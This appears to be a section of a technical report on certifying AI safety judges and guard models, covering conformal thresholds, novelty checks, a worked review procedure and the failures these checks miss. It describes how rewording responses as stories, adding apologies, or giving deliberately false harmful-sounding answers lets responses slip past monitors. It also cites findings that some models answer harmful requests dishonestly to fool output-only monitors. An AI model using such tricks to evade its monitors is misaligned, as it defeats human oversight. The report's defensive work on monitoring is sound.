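*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried using an input's novelty to choose between certified thresholds. Its models pick one option from a list, such as the topic of a news article. If an input is close enough to the reference set, the system uses a threshold certified on familiar data. Otherwise, it uses the stricter of that threshold and one certified on two practice datasets of unfamiliar tasks.

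The researchers tested two models on nine kinds of changed input, with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model. The table gives the average answer rate and the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded the 10% limit. The learned score combines several signs of uncertainty to predict errors.

| Score and threshold | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified on familiar and practice data | 43%, 15 over | 56%, 5 over |
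| Learned score, certified on familiar and practice data | 39%, 8 over | 56%, 3 over |
| Learned score, certified on familiar data | 33%, 4 over | 60%, 6 over |
| Learned score, threshold chosen by distance | 33%, 4 over | 60%, 6 over |
| Learned score, stricter threshold for every input | 33%, 3 over | 53%, 2 over |

Choosing the threshold by distance made almost no difference, because the practice data often didn't give a stricter threshold. Distance alone also ranked errors barely better than chance. On two of the new tasks, the small model was wrong on 30% to 60% of even the 5% of answers it was most confident in, so no confidence threshold could have helped much. At a 5% limit, the full system answered none of the changed inputs with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one. In one run, testing stopped when the strictest threshold failed, although later thresholds would have passed.

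Priye and colleagues studied a change that no novelty score can detect. In a system that sorts users' requests, they kept the requests the same but turned some confident, correct outcomes into errors, much as a new policy would. When they changed 5% of these outcomes, new labels restored accuracy to 91%, but the system then answered only 52% of requests. When they changed 10%, none of the repetitions produced a certificate, which was right because about a tenth of even the confident outcomes were now wrong.

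### A complete procedure for one guard model

Suppose a company runs a guard model on 10,000 chatbot responses a day, about 1% of them harmful.

The operator first writes down the scope: single-turn English conversations, one version of the guard, one version of the policy, and four kinds of harm (weapons, drugs, fraud and self-harm). A program checks the language and format and assigns each conversation to the closest kind of harm. About 9,000 responses a day are in scope. The operator sets limits on the system's errors. It may let through at most 5% of harmful responses of each kind without review, and may block at most 1% of harmless ones. To have 95% confidence in all five limits together, the operator tests each at 99% confidence.

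Next, the operator collects 5,100 examples. Two people label each one under the policy, and a third settles disagreements. The labels need this care because if 5% of the "harmful" ones were wrong, even a perfect guard could appear to let through 15 of 300 examples and fail the test. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels on RewardBench, their largest judge's answer rate fell from 93% to 65%. Flipping 10% cut it to 14%.

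The operator holds out two whole sources, such as a red-team exercise and another chatbot's responses, each with 150 harmful and 150 harmless examples. Of the other 4,500 examples, 1,800 form the reference set, which the operator also uses to propose thresholds. The remaining 2,700 are for certification and consist of 300 harmful examples of each kind and 1,500 harmless ones.

The operator uses the first held-out source to choose the scores. Suppose the guard is wrong on 60 of the source's 300 examples. Reviewing the 100 least confident verdicts would catch 30 of these errors, while reviewing the 40 most novel inputs and then the 60 least confident verdicts among the rest would catch 42. The operator therefore uses both the confidence and novelty scores. The novelty limit is set at the 95th percentile of distances within the reference set.

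The operator can now certify the thresholds. The table shows the tests for "harmless" verdicts on weapons. An example counts as let through only if it passes the novelty check and reaches the threshold.

| Minimum probability of "harmless" | Harmful examples let through, of 300 | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.2% | pass |
| 0.97 | 3 | 3.3% | pass |
| 0.95 | 6 | 4.8% | pass |
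| 0.90 | 10 | 6.6% | fail |

The threshold for weapons is therefore 0.95. A guard that truly let through 1% of harmful responses at this threshold would pass its test 97% of the time, and one that let through 2% would pass 61% of the time. Drugs and fraud also get thresholds. Self-harm gets none, because even at 0.99 the system lets through 8 of 300 examples, which gives a bound of 5.7%. People will therefore review every "harmless" verdict on self-harm. For "harmful" verdicts, a threshold of 0.98 passes because it blocks only 4 of the 1,500 harmless examples, with a bound of 0.8%, whereas 0.95 blocks 9 and fails with a bound of 1.2%.

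The second held-out source is a final check. If the system lets through 2 of its 150 harmful examples, the upper bound on the miss rate is 4.1% at 95% confidence. That is reassuring about this source but doesn't certify other new sources. If the system lets through 12, the operator needs to tighten the novelty limit and check the change on another new source.

On a typical day, the system then divides the responses like this:

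| Group | Responses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 1,000 | People |
| Too novel | 500 | People |
| Low confidence, or "harmless" on self-harm | 1,000 | People |
| Accepted as harmless | 7,400 | Guard |
| Accepted as harmful | 100 | Guard |

The answer rate is 75%. At a minute each, the 2,500 daily reviews take about 42 hours of work. If 90 of the responses in scope are harmful, the certified limits allow four or five a day to get through. They also allow the system to block 89 harmless responses a day, so most of the 100 automatic blocks could be wrong. The operator should probably send all 100 to people, which would add only 4% to the reviewers' work.

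To audit the system, people label a random 150 of the 7,400 responses accepted as harmless each day. Two days without finding a harmful one would show only that fewer than 1% are harmful, which could still mean about 74 a day. Lowering that limit to about five a day takes 30 days, or 4,500 labels, without finding a harmful response. Audits were also slow in *Available Guardrails*, where a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a small rise in confident errors within 2,000 probes in only 11% of cases.

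Signals that need no labels can warn of some changes earlier. The operator can watch the share of responses that are too novel, normally about 6% of those in scope, and the share that the guard classifies as harmful. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, counting the predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each class was, while monitoring confidence or embeddings missed them.

The operator recalibrates when the audit finds too many errors, one of these signals changes, or the company updates the guard or the policy. After either update, the operator repeats the tests, and if the policy changed, also relabels the affected examples. If the operator has used the 2,700 certification examples to retrain the guard or adjust a failed threshold, the next certificate needs 2,700 new ones. Each certificate has a 5% risk of being wrong, so with one a month, the chance of at least one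 false certificate in a year could be as high as 46%. Keeping the yearly risk below 5% would require testing each month's certificate at about 99.6% confidence, which takes more labels.

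## Which wrong verdicts would pass every check?

The procedure above sends a response to people if it is unlike the reference set or if the judge's confidence is too low. A wrong verdict gets through when the response resembles the reference set and the judge's confidence is high enough. Certification limits how often this happens on responses like the certification examples, but it can't limit a kind of error that those examples don't contain.

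### Small changes that reverse the right answer

Chemists see this problem in activity cliffs, pairs of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different effects. *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* explains that replacing a single atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target by a factor of ten to a thousand.

Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 machine-learning methods on 30 drug targets. Two molecules formed a cliff if they were at least 90% similar by one of three measures and their potency differed at least tenfold. Between 9% and 54% of the molecules belonged to at least one cliff, depending on the target. The researchers later found that a software bug had mislabelled some pairs, so the figures here come from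 their *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023).

The typical error on cliff molecules ranged from 0.58 to 1.74 logarithmic units, so predictions were typically off by a factor of about 4 to 55. Errors on these molecules tended to be larger than on the whole test set, by up to 0.52 units. For the method that did best on cliffs, the difference averaged 0.08 units but reached 0.32 on one target. These differences slightly understate the problem because the whole test set includes the cliff molecules. Larger training sets did not reliably narrow the gap.

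A similarity check would have accepted most of these molecules. Van Tilborg and colleagues split the data so that each test molecule had similar molecules in the training set. Even when all of a molecule's cliff partners were in the test set, the training set contained molecules with an average fingerprint similarity to it of about 0.81. Chemists in the studies described earlier used similarity limits between 0.35 and 0.5.

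In text, a word or two can have the same effect. Adding "do not" to the start of "Take these tablets with alcohol" turns dangerous advice into a sensible warning. Changing "two tablets" to "twenty tablets" can change the correct label from safe to unsafe, while the subject, format and most of the words stay the same.

Negating a sentence often barely changes its embedding. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed both equally close. Cao then used a program to negate sentences taken from pairs that people had rated for similarity. For each sentence, he compared the distance to its negation with the distance to the other sentence in the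 pair.

| How people rated the other sentence | Share of cases where the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| Very different (0 to 0.2) | 99% |
| Roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8) | 52% |
| Almost the same (0.8 to 1) | 23% |

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar result for two sentences about grant funding that differed by two words. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

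For embeddings of length one, Euclidean distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity). One of Cao's models gave the polar bear paraphrase a similarity of 0.88 and the negation 0.96, so their distances from the original were 0.49 and 0.28. If the original is the only nearby reference example, any distance limit that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the negation. A kernel density check has the same weakness because it uses the same distances.

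The judge itself processes every word, so it may still interpret the negation correctly and give the right verdict on both versions. But if it makes a mistake, distance and density won't reveal it. Confidence sometimes will, if the judge detects the change but is uncertain about its meaning. A conformal threshold can account for these errors only if the calibration set contains enough of them.

Checking the labels of similar conversations could even make matters worse. If the reference set contains the sensible warning about alcohol, the closest match to the dangerous version is labeled "harmless". A wrong verdict of "harmless" would agree with that label and pass, while the correct verdict would go to review.

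An embedding can contain information about negation that a similarity score doesn't use. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found this in models that match text with images. Adding "not" to a text moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. A second model trained to predict the judge's errors could learn to use that direction.

Cao instead gives more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases:

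w_k = exp(a v_k) / Σ exp(a v_i)

Here v_k measures how much coordinate k helps make a paraphrase closer than a negation, averaged over training examples and rescaled. The parameter a controls how strongly the weights favour such coordinates. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved results on negation by fine-tuning the embedding model on contrasting sentences. Neither remedy was designed to detect a changed dose.

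The most direct test is a paired edit. The operator changes one word or fact in a labelled example so that the correct label reverses, has a person confirm the new label, and counts how often the judge gets both versions right. A judge that always gives both versions the same verdict will be 50% accurate on individual examples but get no complete pairs right.

Random audits find such errors slowly. If a small change makes one in 1,000 accepted verdicts wrong, auditing 150 accepted verdicts a day would find at least one such error on only about 14% of days.

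*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses matched examples on a larger scale, with 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and harmless counterparts, and finds that monitors miss most of the requests the model would answer. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and a monitor catches 78 of those but only 8 of the 20 the model answers. The monitor catches 86% overall, but only 40% of the requests that would get a harmful answer.

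### Changes of style

A judge can also change its verdict when the wording changes but the harm stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* tested this on 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote the responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases.

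Stories caused the most misses. The table gives error rates in per cent before and after the responses became stories.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Only 50 responses were harmful, so each accounts for two percentage points, and WildGuard's increase comes from five responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses, but its overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because it also raised fewer false alarms. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. The paper calls for "clearer applicability domains" for safety judges.

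A novelty check could catch harmful stories if the reference set contained no stories. But people often ask chatbots for fiction, so a reference set drawn from real traffic would probably include many harmless stories. A harmful story could then pass the check because its style resembles those stories and its content resembles known harmful responses. Adding harmless stories to stop false alarms could therefore also stop the check from flagging harmful ones, and the same is true of Swahili conversations.

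Certification can also hide a judge's weakness on stories. If stories make up 2% of the harmful certification examples and the judge confidently misses 36% of them, they add only 0.7 percentage points to its overall miss rate. The certificate would be valid for that mix of styles, but not for an operator who launches a storytelling service.

Adding even one sentence to a response can change a judge's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 language models two copies of the same response, one with an apology added to the start, and asked which was safer. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97 percentage points for the apologetic copy, Command R had a net preference of 49 points for the other copy, and Command R Plus had almost no preference.

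The effect was smaller on more realistic comparisons. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies to one of two models' responses, that model's win rate changed by at most 15 percentage points. These results concern choices between two responses, so they don't show how often an apology would change a verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" on a single response.

Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to apologies. Safe responses often begin with an apology, so a judge that had only learned to look for apologies could agree with people on an ordinary test set. A harmful response that begins with an apology resembles a refusal, so it might get both a low novelty score and a confident "harmless" verdict. Combining several judges reduced the sensitivity to apologies but did not remove it.

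Tests of style need fewer new labels than tests of negation, because rewriting an example in another style should not change its correct label. The operator can rewrite labelled examples in several styles, have people check a sample of the rewrites, and count how often the judge's verdict changes. A judge that gives every version the same verdict could still be wrong each time, so the operator also has to compare the verdicts with the labels.

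### Harmful-sounding answers that are false

A judge can mistake an inaccurate response for a harmful one. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

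A judge may call an answer to a dangerous request "harmful" even though its instructions are false and useless. Whether that verdict is wrong depends on how the policy treats such instructions. Blocking the answer in a live-traffic filter does little damage, but counting it as a successful attack in a safety test exaggerates how much dangerous help the model gives.

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested evaluation methods on 154 dishonest answers from Panfilov and colleagues' data. Every method used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often each method counted these answers as successful jailbreaks.

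| Method | Counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 57.8% |
| Prompted judge with web search | 57.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES, which splits a request into parts and scores each | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| SEAV, the researchers' own method | 42.2% |

SEAV splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant. It then checks which steps depend on others and whether they are in the right order, and scores how well someone could follow the instructions. Adding web search or fact-checking to the other methods barely helped, so access to evidence apparently wasn't enough on its own. Even SEAV accepted more than two-fifths of the answers. Some of those may have been correct by accident, because Wu and colleagues relied on the models' choice to answer dishonestly and did not verify each answer.

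Another test changed the order of steps in 137 harmless how-to guides. When a step was moved ahead of one it depended on, StrongREJECT's method changed only 1.5% of its positive verdicts. SEAV changed 61.0%, but it also changed 9.6% when the new order was still valid. Reordering is a useful paired edit because both versions contain the same steps, so their embeddings may hardly differ.

Some false answers are much easier for people to spot. In an example from *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot explains how to write hate mail using invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. StrongREJECT, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and WildGuard all rated the answer harmful, but a person did not. The researchers also released 5,000 similar answers that most current judges wrongly flag.

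These answers have the format and vocabulary of real instructions, so distance and density checks can miss them. Perplexity might catch the invisible stamps but is less likely to catch a plausible but wrong number. The judge's confidence is unreliable too, because a judge that checks for cooperation and detail will find both. If annotators make the same mistake, the calibration labels are also wrong, and a conformal set can satisfy its guarantee on those labels without containing the correct one.

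The best remedy is to check the facts, with help from subject experts where mistakes are hard to spot. Panfilov and colleagues also detected the dishonest answers reliably with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the internal activations of the model that wrote them. An operator who can see only a chatbot's text can't use this method.

### Wrong labels and changed policies

Wrong labels can make a good judge fail certification, as the weapons example showed, but they can also make a bad judge pass if annotators make the same mistakes it does. In that example, the guard accepted 3 of 300 harmful responses at a threshold of 0.97, which put the upper bound on its miss rate at 3.3%. If annotators had labelled another ten harmful responses harmless and the guard had accepted all ten, the true count would be 13 of 310 and the upper bound would be over 7%, above the 5% limit.

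*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that responses to jailbreaks were harder for both trained annotators and automated judges to assess, particularly when the responses were encoded, told as stories or otherwise unusual. Its combination of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Disagreement between annotators also limited how closely any judge could match the reference labels.

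In *ATBench* (2026), five reviewers did a full audit of the labels on 1,000 records of AI agents' actions, which had already been filtered automatically. They changed the overall verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on only five records, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk and the resulting harm. Operators who set a separate threshold for each kind of harm depend on these finer labels, so a low error rate on the overall verdict isn't enough for them.

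Novelty scores can't reveal label errors because they don't use labels. Confidence can help if the judge confidently disagrees with a label, since one of them must be wrong. But if the judge and the label share a mistake, there is no disagreement to notice. Finding that mistake requires new labels from people, preferably experts in the subject, who haven't seen the old label or the judge's verdict. If the original annotators do random audits, they may repeat the mistake.

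Labels also go out of date when the policy changes. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that decides to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses or prescriptions. A guard model trained to flag medical content may keep blocking the wellness advice.

Editing the policy in a prompted judge's instructions may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges under new policies on prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. One policy allowed any mention of self-harm but prohibited all sexual content. Another prohibited any mention of a listed harm, including neutral information. On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the new policies required changes to more than 15%, so at least a tenth of their verdicts were wrong.

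The judges' accuracy under the original policy barely changed when the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, which suggests that the judges mostly applied a standard they had learned in training. When the researchers didn't mention safety and asked them to sort the prompts into classes 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many answers, so they understood the new policies better than their safety verdicts suggested.

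Most judges also easily followed an absurd policy that prohibited only ball sports. CourtGuard, which looks up the relevant rules and has language models argue the case, reached 90% accuracy when Suleymanov and colleagues gave it Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. That is encouraging, but the ball-sports result suggests that judges follow a rule unrelated to safety more easily than one that contradicts their safety training.

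After a policy change, a judge may remain confident because it is still applying the old policy. Novelty scores don't detect the change, and conformal sets reflect the old policy until the operator relabels examples and recalibrates. If the right label changes for 30 of 1,000 examples, a judge that was right about all 30 and still applies the old policy now gets them all wrong, but its overall accuracy falls by only three points. The operator should therefore separately report accuracy on the examples whose labels changed.

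### Harm outside the text

The harm in a text can depend on who reads it. Advice on skipping meals could be harmless to someone preparing for surgery but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. If the judge receives only the advice, any score calculated from it will be the same for both readers, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Adding the missing information may help, but only if the judge uses it. Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety judges such as Llama Guard missed a large share of harmful cases even when given a profile of the user.

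Harm can also build up over several messages that each look ordinary. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu et al., 2026) simulated long interactions with language models and found "chains of deception" that tests of a single exchange can't reveal. A check on only the latest message has the same limitation. Embedding the whole conversation might let the check detect the harm, although averaging can dilute the signal, as it did for short anomalies in MOOD. The certified system in the last section avoids the problem by sending long conversations to people.

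Sometimes the missing information is the meaning of a new word. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024. Giving the judges a short explanation raised their F1 score by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one judge did slightly worse.

Novelty checks are more promising here. About a quarter of the words in these prompts didn't appear in the large text collection the researchers used to measure word frequency, compared with about 3% in their multilingual prompts. Perplexity or a count of rare words could flag many such prompts, but might miss a common word with a new meaning.

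The judge's confidence score helps only if it drops when context is missing. Conformal calibration can account for these cases if annotators had the missing context when they labelled the examples, but it can't identify which new input is harmful. Reviewers need the same context, so an audit that shows them isolated messages will repeat the judge's mistakes. User reports can reveal harm that neither the judge nor the reviewers could see in the text.

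A guarantee for ordinary inputs also doesn't extend to inputs that someone has chosen to defeat the judge.

### Which checks could catch each failure

The table compares the failures. Most entries are inferences from how the checks work, because the studies above measured judges' errors but didn't test whether novelty or confidence scores would have flagged them.

| Failure | Distance and density | Confidence | Conformal sets and certificates | Other evidence |
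|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation or one changed fact | Rarely, because the versions are so close | Sometimes, if the judge notices the change | Only if calibration includes enough similar cases | Paired edits |
| Change of style | Sometimes, if the style is new to the reference set | Sometimes | Only for the mix of styles in calibration | Labelled examples rewritten in other styles |
| Harmful-sounding but false answer | Rarely, though perplexity may catch nonsense | Rarely | Not if annotators were fooled too | Factual checks, experts, probes |
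| Mistake shared by judge and annotators | No | Rarely | No, because the wrong verdict counts as correct | Fresh labels from independent experts |
| Policy changed after labelling | No | Rarely | Not until the operator relabels and recalibrates | Separate tests on examples whose labels changed |
| Harm across messages or outside the text | Sometimes, with the whole conversation or new words | Sometimes, if the judge recognises the gap | Only if annotators had the missing context | Full conversations, background information, user reports |

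### Users whose inputs look unfamiliar

A stricter novelty limit would catch a few more of these errors, but it would also send more harmless inputs to review. This would disproportionately affect people who write in a rarer language, a dialect or specialist jargon, because their inputs are more likely to look unfamiliar.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless messages a day, 9,800 in English and 200 in Swahili. Its novelty check sends 5% of the English messages and 90% of the Swahili ones to review. That is 490 English and 180 Swahili messages, or 6.7% of the total. An operator who looked only at the overall rate might not notice that a Swahili message is 18 times as likely to go to review as an English one.

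A user whose conversation is sent for review may wait longer, get a worse answer from a less capable model, or have a stranger read a private conversation. The users who are reviewed most often may also wait the longest, because the operator may have few reviewers who speak their language.

Some of these reviews may be unnecessary, because a judge can sometimes interpret an input that is new to the operator's reference set. When Alloula and colleagues explained regional terms in the French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, the judges did not consistently improve. The researchers think this is because most of the judges could already interpret the terms. This doesn't show that the judges were accurate in those languages, and the result may not extend to languages with much less training data.

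An operator could set a separate novelty limit for each language, at the 95th percentile of harmless messages in that language. In the example, this would reduce the expected number of Swahili reviews from 180 to 10. But equalizing review rates wouldn't make the judge equally accurate in every language. If it misses more harm in Swahili, reviewing fewer Swahili messages would expose Swahili speakers to more of that harm.

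The operator therefore also needs to test the judge in Swahili. To certify a miss rate below 5% with 99% confidence, as in the procedure above, the test needs at least 90 harmful Swahili examples, and the system must let none of them through. Until that test is complete, the operator can report review rates and waiting times for each language and hire reviewers who speak the languages with the highest review rates.
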